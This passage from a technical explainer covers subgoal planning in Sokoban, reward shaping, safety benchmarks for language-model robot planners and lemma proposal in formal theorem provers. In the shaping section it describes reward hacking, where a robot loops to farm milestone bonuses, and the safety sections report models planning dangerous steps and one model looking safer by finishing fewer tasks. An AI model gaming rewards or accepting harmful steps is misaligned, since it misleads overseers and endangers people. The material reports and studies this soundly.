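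Some of that 17% may come from the recordings, because the agent that made them was still learning and its solutions included detours that the proposer could copy. The dead ends must come from the proposer's own errors, because every recording ended in a solution and so contained no dead-end states.

The value function can filter out useless subgoals only if its noise is smaller than the progress it has to detect. Nearby states that were equally far from the solution had value estimates with a standard deviation of 2.43, while a move towards the solution raised the estimate by 1.34 on average. In 64% of cases, at least one of these equally distant states probably had a higher estimate than the best state one move ahead. For states four moves closer to the solution, the figure fell to 29%. Subgoals further ahead are therefore easier to tell apart from useless ones, provided the proposer can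 still predict them well.

kSubS can tolerate its bad proposals because it searches with the exact rules before moving anything, so a dead end costs it only computation. An agent that carried out each proposal at once would have no such protection. If 5% of its subgoals were dead ends and the errors were independent, it would get through ten subgoals safely only 60% of the time.

### Why a push can be permanent

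A Sokoban player can push a box but not pull it. To move a box away from a wall, the player would have to stand between the two, where there is no room. A box against a long wall can therefore only slide along it, and a box in a corner cannot move at all. If that corner is not a target, the puzzle becomes unsolvable, whereas walking to the wrong square only wastes a few moves.

A program can easily recognise a dead end caused by a box in a corner, but dead ends caused by several boxes blocking one another are much harder to find. Czechowski and colleagues note that deciding whether a Sokoban board can be solved is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every board.

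A learned reachability check could test whether the goal can be reached from the subgoal, but it would need a long range. For example, Zhao and colleagues' feasibility evaluator cannot distinguish a dead end from a good subgoal that is more than 15 steps from the goal.

### Achieving subgoals in the wrong order

Even when each subgoal is part of the goal, achieving one may get in the way of another. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the 1970s. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

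The goal divides naturally into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", but neither is a good place to start:

- If the robot starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again, because it cannot move B with A on top.
- If it starts with "B on C", it can do so in one move. But A is now under both other blocks, so the robot has to take B off C before it can free A.

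Either way, the robot has to undo the subgoal it achieved and takes five moves in all. The shortest plan takes three moves, putting C on the table, B on C, and then A on B. The first of these moves achieves neither subgoal, so a scorer that counts achieved subgoals ranks it below putting B on C straight away. A penalty for undoing subgoals would make recovery harder, since the robot would lose points for correcting its mistake.

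With blocks, reaching subgoals in the wrong order adds two moves, but in Sokoban it can make the puzzle unsolvable. A box pushed onto the nearest target may block the only passage to the other targets, and there may be no room to push it out again.

### When the milestone replaces the goal

Designers often add a reward for each milestone because the goal itself is too far away to guide learning. This can make the milestone worth more than the goal. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 1 each time it enters a doorway, and a charger three moves further on is worth 10 and ends the episode. The robot can step out of the doorway and back in again, collecting the bonus every two moves. With a discount factor of 0.95, counting from the first bonus, the two plans are worth

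- looping forever: 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.26
- taking the bonus once and going to the charger: 1 + 10 × 0.95³ = 9.57.

Without the bonus, going to the charger is worth 8.57 and looping is worth 0. The bonus reverses this ranking, which makes this a case of reward hacking. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the problem worse, with looping worth 50.25 and the charger plan worth 10.70.

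Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training a simulated bicycle rider. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), recounts that they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk in robot soccer, where rewards for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

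Giving each bonus only once stops the looping, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which path is preferred. Suppose the charger is five moves away, or seven by a route that passes a milestone on the third move. The direct route is worth 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.15. The detour is worth 10 × 0.95⁶ + 0.95² = 8.25, so a single bonus makes the robot take the longer route.

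### Potential-based shaping

A safer way to reward progress is to charge the robot for losing it. Give every state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. Then add to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the best policies unchanged. The reason is that the added rewards cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short derivation. Over T moves, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

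[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first state and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these potentials cancel. The starting potential is the same for every plan from that state. If the final term is zero, shaping shifts the value of all plans by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

In the doorway example, if the doorway has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, entering the doorway now gives a reward of 0.95. Leaving it one move later gives a reward of −1, which is −0.95 after discounting, so the two rewards cancel in each loop. The charger plan is again worth 8.57.

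With other potentials, a robot may receive a positive shaping reward on every move of a loop and still gain no advantage from looping. If the potential at the robot's position is −10, standing still gives it 0.95 × (−10) + 10 = 0.5 per move, for a discounted total of 10 if it waits forever. Going to the charger, where the potential is 0, also gives it a discounted total of 10 from shaping.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

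- The potential depends on the state alone, and the shaping formula uses the same discount factor as the task.
- If an episode can end, every final state has a potential of zero.
- If an episode can go on forever, the potential is bounded and the discount factor is below 1.
- Without discounting, every policy eventually ends the episode.

Breaking the second condition can make a dead end attractive. If the locked closet ended the episode and had a potential of 5, the robot would receive a bonus for entering it, with no later penalty to cancel the bonus.

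The potentials also fail to cancel completely when a search stops early. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that with a limit of H steps, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) remains in the return and depends on where the policy ends up. A planner that looks five moves ahead therefore uses the potential to score the last predicted state, and errors in the potential mislead it as errors in any scorer would. Setting that last term to zero would restore the original ranking but remove the guidance.

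Even an inaccurate potential leaves the best policies unchanged. This holds in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), where the potentials come from a model that interprets images. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but the guidance in current systems often changes during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials in 2012.

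Some designers give up the guarantee anyway. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which rewards web-browsing agents for subgoals, argues that the true potentials are rarely known in such complex environments. Not knowing them is likely to slow learning from shaping, but it does not invalidate the guarantee.

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for agents that answer questions by inspecting images over many steps. A verifier tracked which subgoals had valid evidence and completed prerequisites. One reward was based on changes in the share of verified subgoals, and the other credited the full share again at every step. Agents rewarded for changes completed 3.2 percentage points more of the 500 test episodes, a modest gain.

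ViStep-RL's reward uses the idea of a potential but lacks the guarantee, because the final share of verified subgoals stays in the return. An agent that verifies nine of ten equally weighted subgoals can earn 90% of the available progress reward without finishing the task, although it must finish the task to earn all of it.

Shaping also cannot fix a reward that lacks a penalty for some harm, because it preserves the ranking of plans under the original reward. A plan that breaks a vase still ranks as high as one that goes around it.

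### Dangerous steps in plans that work

Language models that plan for robots often produce plans that reach the goal but do harm on the way. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on a benchmark called DESPITE. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal, but so does putting it in a drawer, out of the child's reach. The model is told that the child is near the table, but not that leaving the knife there counts as dangerous. A program then uses a set of logical rules to check whether any step of the plan triggers a danger.

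On the 1,044 hardest tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan only 0.4% of the time, but just over 28% of its plans were dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5, on its highest reasoning setting, planned almost as well, and 81.4% of its working plans were safe. A reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced working plans more than 99% of the time, but only 56.7% of them were safe. The researchers ran the Google and OpenAI models in November 2025. Newer models may be safer, but skill at planning alone would not show that they are.

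Zhang and colleagues measured caution separately from skill by running each plan as if every step were possible and recording whether it avoided danger. From Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model to its 405-billion-parameter one, the share of working plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share of plans that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. A weak model could avoid danger just because its plan never reaches the dangerous step, but in all 50 plans the researchers inspected by hand, the automatic label matched their judgement of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger.

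A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, drafted the dangers in DESPITE from hospital injury records, a database of social norms and existing household tasks. At least one person then reviewed each task that passed the automatic checks, and the reviewers rejected about a third of them. They rejected 55% of the tasks based on social norms, such as not interrupting a church service. People may therefore disagree more about these dangers than about dangers such as a knife near a child.

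*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) examines when the harm occurs. Its 243 household tasks contain about 12 potential hazards each, such as a metal spoon left inside a microwave. Among tasks that models finished unsafely after reviewing their own plans, 67% involved hazards only during execution, 19% only afterwards and 14% at both times. Checking only the final state would have missed the 67%.

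The models were better at recognising individual unsafe actions than at producing safe plans. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of unsafe actions, but only about 51% of its plans were free of hazards. Farag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply safety knowledge over long plans. The gap may also arise partly because misses accumulate. A planner that independently caught 91.8% of hazards would catch all 12 only 36% of the time. This explains less of the gap for Gemini 3 Pro, which caught 99.2% of unsafe actions but produced hazard-free plans at most 85% of the time.

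CAPSafe defines hazards by its researchers' own rules, which draw on safety practice, earlier work and suggestions from language models. The rules count a cabinet left open after the task as a hazard, and the main safety rate treats it the same as metal in a running microwave. The rate therefore measures compliance with these detailed rules more directly than it measures serious harm.

### What safety checks actually check

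Some checks classify an action as "unsafe" when it is impossible. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) puts a small rule-based program between a language model and a simulated household robot. Before each action, the program checks conditions such as whether the robot has found the object it is about to pick up, or opened the container it is about to put something in. If an action fails, the language model rewrites only the rest of that subgoal. With this check, the share of steps the simulator carried out successfully rose by up to 11 percentage points.

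The rules in SAGE come from the simulator's definitions of its actions, so they do not test whether an action does harm. The knife plan would pass, since a robot can easily put a knife on a table. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a formal verifier that can also enforce explicit safety constraints, but in its standard tests "unsafe" mostly means that an action's preconditions do not hold. The verifier cannot detect a danger that is missing from its description of the world. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a plan can meet its specification without being physically safe.

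Checking for harm directly can make a planner too cautious. When Gemini 3 Pro judged single actions in CAPSafe, it missed 0.8% of the unsafe ones but rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. In a separate test, the models reviewed their complete plans for hazards and revised them before execution. The table shows the percentage of tasks before and after this review. The models had safety guidelines and examples of safe plans in both cases.

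| Model | Goal reached | No hazards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8 → 60.9 | 60.9 → 70.0 | 53.1 → 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3 → 78.6 | 60.9 → 72.4 | 53.5 → 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.8 → 90.1 | 79.4 → 84.8 | 76.1 → 78.2 |

Claude clearly benefited. Gemini completed five more tasks safely, a gain that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini's plans became safer partly because more of them failed. The share that avoided every hazard but did not reach the goal rose from 8% to 22%. If safety is measured alone, a planner can therefore score higher by completing fewer tasks.

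While these models reviewed their own plans, *SkillWeaver* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate verifier when searching for robot demonstrations in simulation. After each subgoal, a vision-language model checks whether the robot completed it and whether the robot knocked over or severely damaged other objects. The prompt gives these examples of harm, but the model proposes its own detailed criteria for each subgoal.

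The verifier also scores overall progress from 0 to 100. The score falls if an action undoes a useful subgoal or causes severe damage. But if the robot completes the whole task, the verifier is instructed to give a score of 100, even if some of the robot's actions were unsafe. In the vase example, the robot would lose points for breaking the vase but would still score 100 once it reached the charger.

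With a limit of four search expansions, the search succeeded in 58.3% of trials when it used the verifier's scores and in 8.3% when it did not. The scores therefore help the search complete tasks, but these results do not measure how much harm the safety check prevents. The verifier's final decisions matched hand-written success conditions 99.5% of the time when it had the simulator's exact data and 78.8% when it had only images. Those conditions test whether the robot did the task, so the match rates do not measure how often the verifier overlooks damage.

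## What bad subgoals cost and when checking them pays

Every check on a subgoal takes time and introduces some errors. Checking is worthwhile only if the failed searches it prevents would have been worse than the added time and errors. A short calculation shows roughly when this is true.

### The cost of each subgoal reached

Suppose a planner has four choices at every step and its goal is 12 steps away. Without subgoals, it has to search 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. If it is given the states it should reach after four, eight and twelve steps, it only has to do three searches of 4⁴ = 256 sequences each, or 768 in total.

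A learned proposer doesn't always suggest the right states. Let p be the share of its proposals that the planner can reach in four steps. Let S be the average cost of finding the way to a reachable subgoal, and F the cost of looking for a way to an unreachable one before giving up. On average, the planner meets (1 − p)/p unreachable proposals for each reachable one, so each subgoal it reaches costs

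S + F(1 − p)/p.

Suppose half the proposed subgoals are reachable. The planner tries 100 sequences when a search succeeds and all 256 when it fails. On average it fails once for each success, so reaching a subgoal takes 100 + 256 = 356 sequences.

Now add a verifier that costs v per check. It accepts a share a of the reachable proposals and a share b of the unreachable ones, so its false-reject rate is 1 − a and its false-accept rate is b. A proposal is both reachable and accepted with probability pa. For each success, the planner therefore runs 1/(pa) checks and wastes (1 − p)b/(pa) searches on false accepts. The cost per subgoal becomes

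S + [v + F(1 − p)b] / (pa).

With v = 1, a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, the checks take about 2 units, the successful search 100 and the failed searches 27, for a total of 129. The table shows how the saving depends on the proposer.

| Share of proposals that are reachable | Cost without a check | Cost with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,404 | 353 |
| 50% | 356 | 129 |
| 90% | 128 | 104 |
| 99% | 103 | 101 |

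Comparing the two formulas shows that the check pays when

v < F(1 − p)(a − b).

When half the proposals are reachable, the right-hand side is about 109, so the check would be worth running even if it took as much computation as a successful search. When 99% are reachable, the right-hand side is about 2. A verifier is never worth running if it accepts good and bad proposals at the same rate.

In this example, false accepts raise the cost more than false rejects do. If the verifier accepted half of the unreachable proposals instead of a tenth, the cost would rise from 129 to 237. If it accepted only half of the reachable ones, the cost would rise to 155. These figures assume that the proposer can always supply another good subgoal at no added cost. If each proposal costs g to generate, the right-hand side of the condition falls by g(1 − a), because the planner has to replace every good proposal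 the verifier wrongly rejects. Extra proposals don't help if the verifier rejects every route that works.

Even unchecked subgoals appear to shorten the search greatly here. Searching with three of them takes 1,068 sequences, compared with 16.8 million without subgoals. The search without subgoals would take fewer sequences only if fewer than about one proposal in 22,000 were reachable. But few planners try every sequence. Most use a scorer to search step by step, which is a much stronger baseline. The formulas also count a subgoal as a success once the planner reaches it, even if it leads to a dead end.

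### AdaSubS: checking only when unsure

Distant subgoals save more search but are harder to propose correctly. Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Precise*, address this with AdaSubS, a successor to kSubS that has several proposers, each trained for a different distance. For Sokoban the distances are eight, four and two moves. The search works as follows:

1. Take the highest-valued state that the eight-move proposer has not yet tried. If there is none, use the four-move proposer, and then the two-move one.
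2. Propose a subgoal from that state.
3. Have a learned verifier estimate the chance that the low-level policy, which chooses the individual moves, can reach the subgoal. Accept the subgoal if the estimate is above 0.99 and reject it if it is below 0.1.
4. If the estimate is in between, run the low-level policy in the game's exact rules and see whether it arrives.
5. Add each accepted subgoal to the list of states to explore, and return to the longest distance.
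6. When a subgoal solves the puzzle, run the low-level policy along the whole chain to fill in the moves.

AdaSubS stops searching once it finds a chain of subgoals, so the last step catches any false accept in that chain too late to repair the plan. The threshold for accepting is strict because a single false accept can leave the puzzle unsolved, while a false reject usually just makes the search longer. On Sokoban, 97% of the subgoals that the verifier accepts are reachable, and it wrongly rejects only 1% of the reachable ones. It decides about 70% of cases without the low-level policy.

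To train the verifier, the researchers ran the low-level policy on each subgoal the proposers suggested and recorded whether the policy reached it. The labels therefore describe what this policy can do, not what a perfect player could do. For Sokoban, they trained the proposers and the policy on half of the recordings and the verifier on the other half, since a policy tends to do better on puzzles it has already seen.

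Proposed subgoals are less often reachable when they are more moves ahead. In Sokoban, nearly 90% of four-move subgoals were reachable, compared with 50% of 16-move ones. On the Rubik's Cube, the share fell from over 99% at three moves to about 82% at four.

Zawalski and colleagues tested each planner with and without the verifier on 1,000 problems per task. INT is a benchmark in which the planner proves mathematical inequalities. The budget is the number of states the search may visit. In cells with two numbers, the first is the success rate without the verifier and the second is the rate with it.

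| Planner | Sokoban, 100 states | INT, 50 states | INT, 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search over single steps | 45.9% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| kSubS, one distance | 4.7% → 26.0% | 0.2% → 4.0% | 90.7% → 89.6% |
| AdaSubS, several distances | 63.4% → 72.2% | 51.5% → 59.0% | 95.5% → 95.7% |

The verifier added 7 to 9 points to AdaSubS on small budgets but had no measurable effect on the large one. Proposing subgoals at several distances helped far more, though on Sokoban AdaSubS used the eight-move proposer 92% of the time and the two-move proposer less than 1%.

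The formula helps explain why the verifier added so little. In the example, a failed search used 256 sequences. In AdaSubS, the low-level policy follows a single path and stops after at most ten moves, so a verifier has much less waste to prevent. With a large budget, that waste matters little anyway.

Generating proposals took most of the computation. On an average Sokoban puzzle, AdaSubS called its proposers 3,389 times, its verifier 211 times and its low-level policy 248 times. When the researchers had each proposer consider 4 candidates at a time instead of 16, proposer calls fell to 848, running time fell from 54 to 31 seconds, and the success rate did not drop.

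The order of the search also matters because the value function makes errors. A variant called *Strongest-first* always picks the highest-valued state and tries every subgoal distance there before moving on. It solved 54.6% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 72.2% for AdaSubS. The researchers suspect that Strongest-first spends too long in regions the value function overrates, while AdaSubS tries long subgoals elsewhere before returning with short ones.

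### When subgoals beat searching step by step

*What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) compared kSubS and AdaSubS with three planners that search over single actions: best-first search, A* and Monte Carlo tree search. All five used the same value function, and the single-action planners also used a trained policy to pick the most promising actions. The tasks were Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube, INT and sliding-tile puzzles.

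The researchers counted every state a planner visited, including the ones the low-level policy passed through between subgoals. Some earlier studies had counted only the subgoals, so a planner that took 80 moves through ten subgoals would count as visiting ten states.

Subgoals did not always help with the full count. On the Rubik's Cube, the subgoal planners won by a wide margin when the training recordings came from four different solving methods, but the gap disappeared when they came from a single method. Different methods take very different numbers of moves, so a value function trained on a mixture of them gives inconsistent estimates of the distance to the solution.

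Adding random noise to the values had a similar effect. Best-first search solved nearly every problem with the original values, but its success rate fell as the noise grew, in some cases to zero. AdaSubS's success rate hardly changed. Zawalski and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the planner picks the best-scoring of three candidates. Each candidate is randomly placed up to k steps closer to the goal or further from it, and its score is off by up to 20 steps in either direction. The planner advances 0.025 steps per choice with single steps and 1.4 with eight-step subgoals. The latter is about 0.175 steps per move, seven times the single-step rate. With perfect values, both planners would advance equally fast per move, but when values are noisy, longer subgoals make progress easier to tell apart from the noise, as with kSubS.

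That model treats every proposal as reachable, so it shows the benefit of long subgoals but leaves out their main drawback. A version of kSubS with subgoals twice as long had beaten best-first search on familiar Sokoban boards. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed the board layout, probably because fewer of its proposals were valid and reachable. A planner that picks from a fixed list of legal moves doesn't have this problem. AdaSubS and kSubS with shorter subgoals still did better than the single-action planners on the new layouts.

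Subgoals also helped when there were many possible actions. The researchers gave the Rubik's Cube 100 copies of each move, which leaves the puzzle unchanged but fills a list of top actions with duplicates. Every single-action planner's success rate fell below 35%, while the subgoal planners did about as well as before.

In Sokoban, dead ends made up 8.9% of the states AdaSubS encountered, compared with 13.7% for A* and 22.0% for Monte Carlo tree search. The training recordings contain no dead ends, so the value function never learns to score them low, but the proposers also have no examples of them to imitate. A planner that relies more on its proposers and less on its value function therefore enters fewer dead ends.

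These results support using subgoals when values are unreliable, there are many possible actions, or dead ends are common. They come from puzzles with exact rules, and half of the study's researchers had also worked on AdaSubS. Two other subgoal planners, HIPS and HIPS-ε, generally failed to solve the problems within a reasonable budget, so not every subgoal planner has this advantage.

### The lemma that proves everything

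Formal proof offers a cleaner test because the final check is exact. Proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Isabelle, verify every step of a mathematical proof. To prove a hard theorem, a planner can propose *lemmas*, intermediate statements from which the theorem follows. Each lemma is a subgoal, and a false lemma is an unreachable subgoal because it can't be proved.

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (Nagashima and Goc, 2026) uses an extreme case to show that a lemma can be useful without being provable. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the lemma "False" immediately proves any theorem, but nobody can prove "False". The lemma "True" has the opposite fault, because it takes no effort to prove but makes the theorem no easier.

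A planner that tests only whether the theorem follows from its lemmas will accept "False", and one that tests only whether it can prove the lemmas will accept "True". Testing for both isn't enough, because a lemma that restates the theorem implies it and is provable if the theorem is, but makes no progress. Nagashima and Goc therefore also require the lemma to be easier to prove than the theorem.

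A lemma's wording can be a poor guide to how easy the lemma is to prove. In the main example, two programs reverse a list. One moves the elements, one at a time, onto the front of a second list. The other reverses everything after the first element and then puts the first element at the end. The theorem is that the two programs give the same result if the second list starts out empty. A direct proof by induction gets stuck because the second list is no longer empty after one move. The lemma that works covers every possible second list, so it is more general than the theorem, yet it is easier to prove.

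Their prover generates many candidate lemmas by filling in templates and altering the current goal, and most of them are useless. It first looks for counterexamples with QuickCheck, which tries random inputs, and then with the slower Nitpick, which searches systematically through small cases. It then temporarily assumes all the surviving lemmas and runs Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main automatic prover, on the goal. If Sledgehammer succeeds, its proof shows which lemmas it used. The prover then removes one of those lemmas at a time and reruns Sledgehammer to find other sets that would also work.

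The order matters because Sledgehammer could use a false assumption to prove almost anything. Nagashima and Goc describe the design and work through examples but report no success rates.

### What counterexample filters catch

A genuine counterexample proves that a lemma is false, so a filter that rejects lemmas only when it finds one never rejects a true lemma. It still accepts some false lemmas, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a lemma is true. In the cost formula, a is 1 and b is the share of false lemmas that the filter accepts.

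*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies such filters to proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified in Isabelle. A language model suggests the next proof step, Isabelle carries it out, and the filters examine what remains to be proved. For one theorem about overflow in signed arithmetic, the model suggested 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to states that duplicated others, and the filters refuted 52.3% of the remaining states, which left about 2,250 to explore.

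This theorem is not typical. The filters found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per search across all the theorems and 11.1 in the searches that had any, which implies that only about one search in eight had any. He et al. report that filtering saves effort but does not directly raise the success rate.

One reason may be that most bad suggestions fail before they reach the filters. In failed searches on one set of theorems, Isabelle rejected 70% of the suggested steps with an error, most often because the model had cited a lemma that didn't exist. Each of these errors uses up one attempted step, so a filter can't save much by predicting them.

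False lemmas are a bigger problem when a model plans a whole proof in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to prove in Lean that short programs meet their specifications. The model breaks each theorem into lemmas, breaks the hardest of these down further, and then tries to prove whatever is left. Each breakdown has to pass two tests:

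- Lean confirms that the theorem really follows from the proposed lemmas. This test rejected 45% to 59% of the attempted breakdowns, depending on the benchmark.
- A version of QuickCheck looks for a counterexample to each lemma. Between 31.8% and 46.4% of whole runs ended because at least one lemma failed.

One test checks whether a subgoal is useful, and the other checks whether it is reachable. The subgoal "False" would pass the usefulness test but fail the reachability test. The percentages can't be added because a run contains many attempts to break a goal into subgoals.

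To judge whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem, Li and colleagues count the logical and program operations in each statement. In one example the theorem has 18 and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. The score for a split depends mostly on its most complicated lemma, so splitting off several trivial lemmas and leaving one as hard as the theorem gets almost no credit. The count is crude, as the list-reversal lemma suggests, but on the benchmark Verina, a randomly chosen theorem that the system later proved had a better score about 90% of the time than a randomly chosen one it failed to prove.

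Breaking theorems down clearly helped. On Verina, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the theorems when it wrote whole proofs, 54.4% when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the lemmas, and 58.2% when the trained model supplied them. The versions with lemmas also used a search procedure that gave many more chances to revise, so the lemmas may not account for the whole gain.

### Why long plans fail

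The proofs that Goedel-Code-Prover found used 8 to 17 lemmas on average, depending on the benchmark. A plan of that length needs a very reliable proposer. If a plan has ten lemmas and each is true with an independent probability of 0.9, the chance that all ten are true is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

With 17 lemmas, the chance is 17%. A ten-lemma plan would have an even chance only if each lemma were true about 93% of the time.

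A filter can save the planner from working on many incorrect plans, though it can't make more of the plans correct. If it catches 80% of false lemmas, it immediately discards 57% of the ten-lemma plans, and 80% of the remaining plans contain only true lemmas.

The same arithmetic suggests that Goedel-Code-Prover's proposer was fairly good. If each run had proposed ten lemmas, a 40% discard rate would mean that the filter refuted only about 5% of them. Runs may have proposed more, which would make the refuted share smaller, but the filter will also have missed some false lemmas.

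Real errors are probably not independent. A model that misapplies a definition may get several lemmas in the same plan wrong. For a given overall error rate, this concentrates the false lemmas in fewer plans, so more than 35% of plans would be entirely correct. Each flawed plan would also contain more false lemmas on average, making it harder to repair.

Repairing a plan takes fewer lemmas than starting again. To get ten true lemmas, a planner needs about 11 if it can replace only the false ones, but about 29, or 2.9 plans, if it throws away the whole plan whenever one lemma is false.

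### Learning from disproofs and abandoned attempts

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of repair. The system first writes a *blueprint*, a dependency graph of definitions and lemmas. A language model with access to Lean then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. If any attempt fails, another call to the model revises the blueprint, keeping the lemmas already proved, and the cycle repeats.

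The system gets different information from each kind of failure. If a lemma seems false, the prover can try to prove its negation. If it succeeds, Lean has confirmed that the lemma is false, and the prover adds an explanation and a suggested correction. In one problem, the blueprint included a lemma stating that every function on the natural numbers that never decreases and satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n) must be a power of n. The prover refuted this with the function that is always zero and identified the missing condition, f(1) = 1, which was added to the next blueprint.

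If the prover runs out of budget before proving or disproving a lemma, it has to write a report called a *forfeit*. The report covers whether the lemma seems false or merely too hard, where the attempt stalled, and what to change. For example, one lemma stated that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five different whole-number roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover used up its budget on low-level algebra, but its report divided the problem into cases according to which coefficient was nonzero. The next blueprint turned each case into a lemma, and the prover solved all of them.

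A forfeit is less reliable than a disproof because the prover may wrongly judge a lemma too hard. But a forfeit lets the planner treat the unproved lemma as a subgoal that may need a closer intermediate step, instead of rejecting it as unreachable.

On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, the prover disproved at least one lemma in 292 problems. The first blueprint was enough to solve 200 problems, and up to 16 revisions raised the total to 508, or 75.6%. Chung and colleagues did not test the system without disproofs or forfeits, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from them rather than from more attempts.

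Problems the system solved cost an average of $0.21 each, while those it failed to solve cost an average of $1.14. It failed on only a quarter of the problems, but these accounted for almost two-thirds of the $294 total.

### Pricing a plan before trying it

A planner could avoid some of that cost by estimating in advance how much work a plan will take. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, do this for proofs in Lean. LEVER keeps a graph of goals and *decompositions*, which are sets of lemmas that together prove a goal. A goal needs only one decomposition to work, but a decomposition needs all of its lemmas. The remaining costs are therefore

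cost of a decomposition = sum of the costs of its lemmas

cost of a goal = cost of its cheapest decomposition.

A prover can never finish a decomposition that contains a false lemma, because no amount of search will prove that lemma. If one of ten lemmas is false, the decomposition fails even if the prover has already proved the other nine and has no work left on them.

A language model predicts the cost of proving each open lemma by reading its statement and choosing one of seven price ranges. LEVER adds up these predictions and compares the total with the predicted cost of drawing a fresh decomposition and finishing the proof from there. Because the predictions are noisy, it switches only if the fresh decomposition is cheaper by a set factor. Suppose that factor is 1.5 and the predicted cost with a fresh decomposition is $0.20, which puts the threshold at $0.30. If the current decomposition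 has three lemmas with predicted costs of $0.04, $0.06 and $0.25, the total is $0.35, so LEVER rejects it before working on any of the lemmas.

The comparison excludes money already spent, since switching can't recover it. That money still counts towards the overall budget, and LEVER uses it to improve later predictions. If the original prediction has the same weight as one real attempt, the new estimate after a single attempt is the geometric mean of the predicted and actual costs. For example, a predicted cost of $0.10 and an actual cost of $0.40 give a new estimate of $0.20.

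Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an agent from NearAI that works on the whole proof in one long conversation. Both used the same language model and had a budget of $3 per problem for 80 hard PutnamBench problems. LEVER solved 96.3% of them at an average cost of $0.95, while the NearAI agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. The researchers chose the problems partly because they had been expensive for the NearAI agent in an earlier run, so the comparison may favour LEVER.

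The researchers attribute the saving mainly to shorter conversations. LEVER works on each lemma with only the context that lemma needs, so it read 17.9 million tokens per problem, compared with 42.0 million for an agent that rereads the whole proof at every turn. Less of the saving came from rejecting plans in advance. On one problem, LEVER rejected its first decomposition from the predictions alone and proved the theorem with the second, but the researchers note that such cases are rare.

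The predictions took less than 1% of LEVER's spending, so they need to prevent only a few failures to pay for themselves. But they can be wrong in either direction, and LEVER's judgement that a lemma is false can also be wrong. Goedel-Architect requires a formal disproof, while LEVER relies on informal reasoning. Informal reasoning saves the work of disproving the lemma but could lead LEVER to drop a decomposition that would have worked.

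Proposing no subgoals is sometimes the most efficient choice. The language model in these tests tended to split even simple problems into lemmas, and each new lemma starts another conversation. LEVER therefore requires a direct proof whenever the predicted effort of proving a goal is low enough, or the goal is already five levels below the original theorem.

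## Planning cautiously when the model may be wrong

A planner can also keep using a doubtful world model and the proposals based on it, but prefer plans for which the model is probably right. Suppose the robot's world model predicts a second opening in the wall, in the middle row, where the training pictures were too dark to show the wall clearly. If the opening exists, the robot can reach the charger in six moves instead of ten, and the shortcut has a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, compared with 0.39 for the route through the door. An ordinary planner takes the shortcut no matter how doubtful the prediction is.

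### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The simplest cautious method lowers the reward for every step on which the model may be wrong:

penalised reward = r − λu.

Here u is the model's estimated error for that state and action, and λ sets how much weight the planner gives it. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) developed this method for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try new actions to correct its model.

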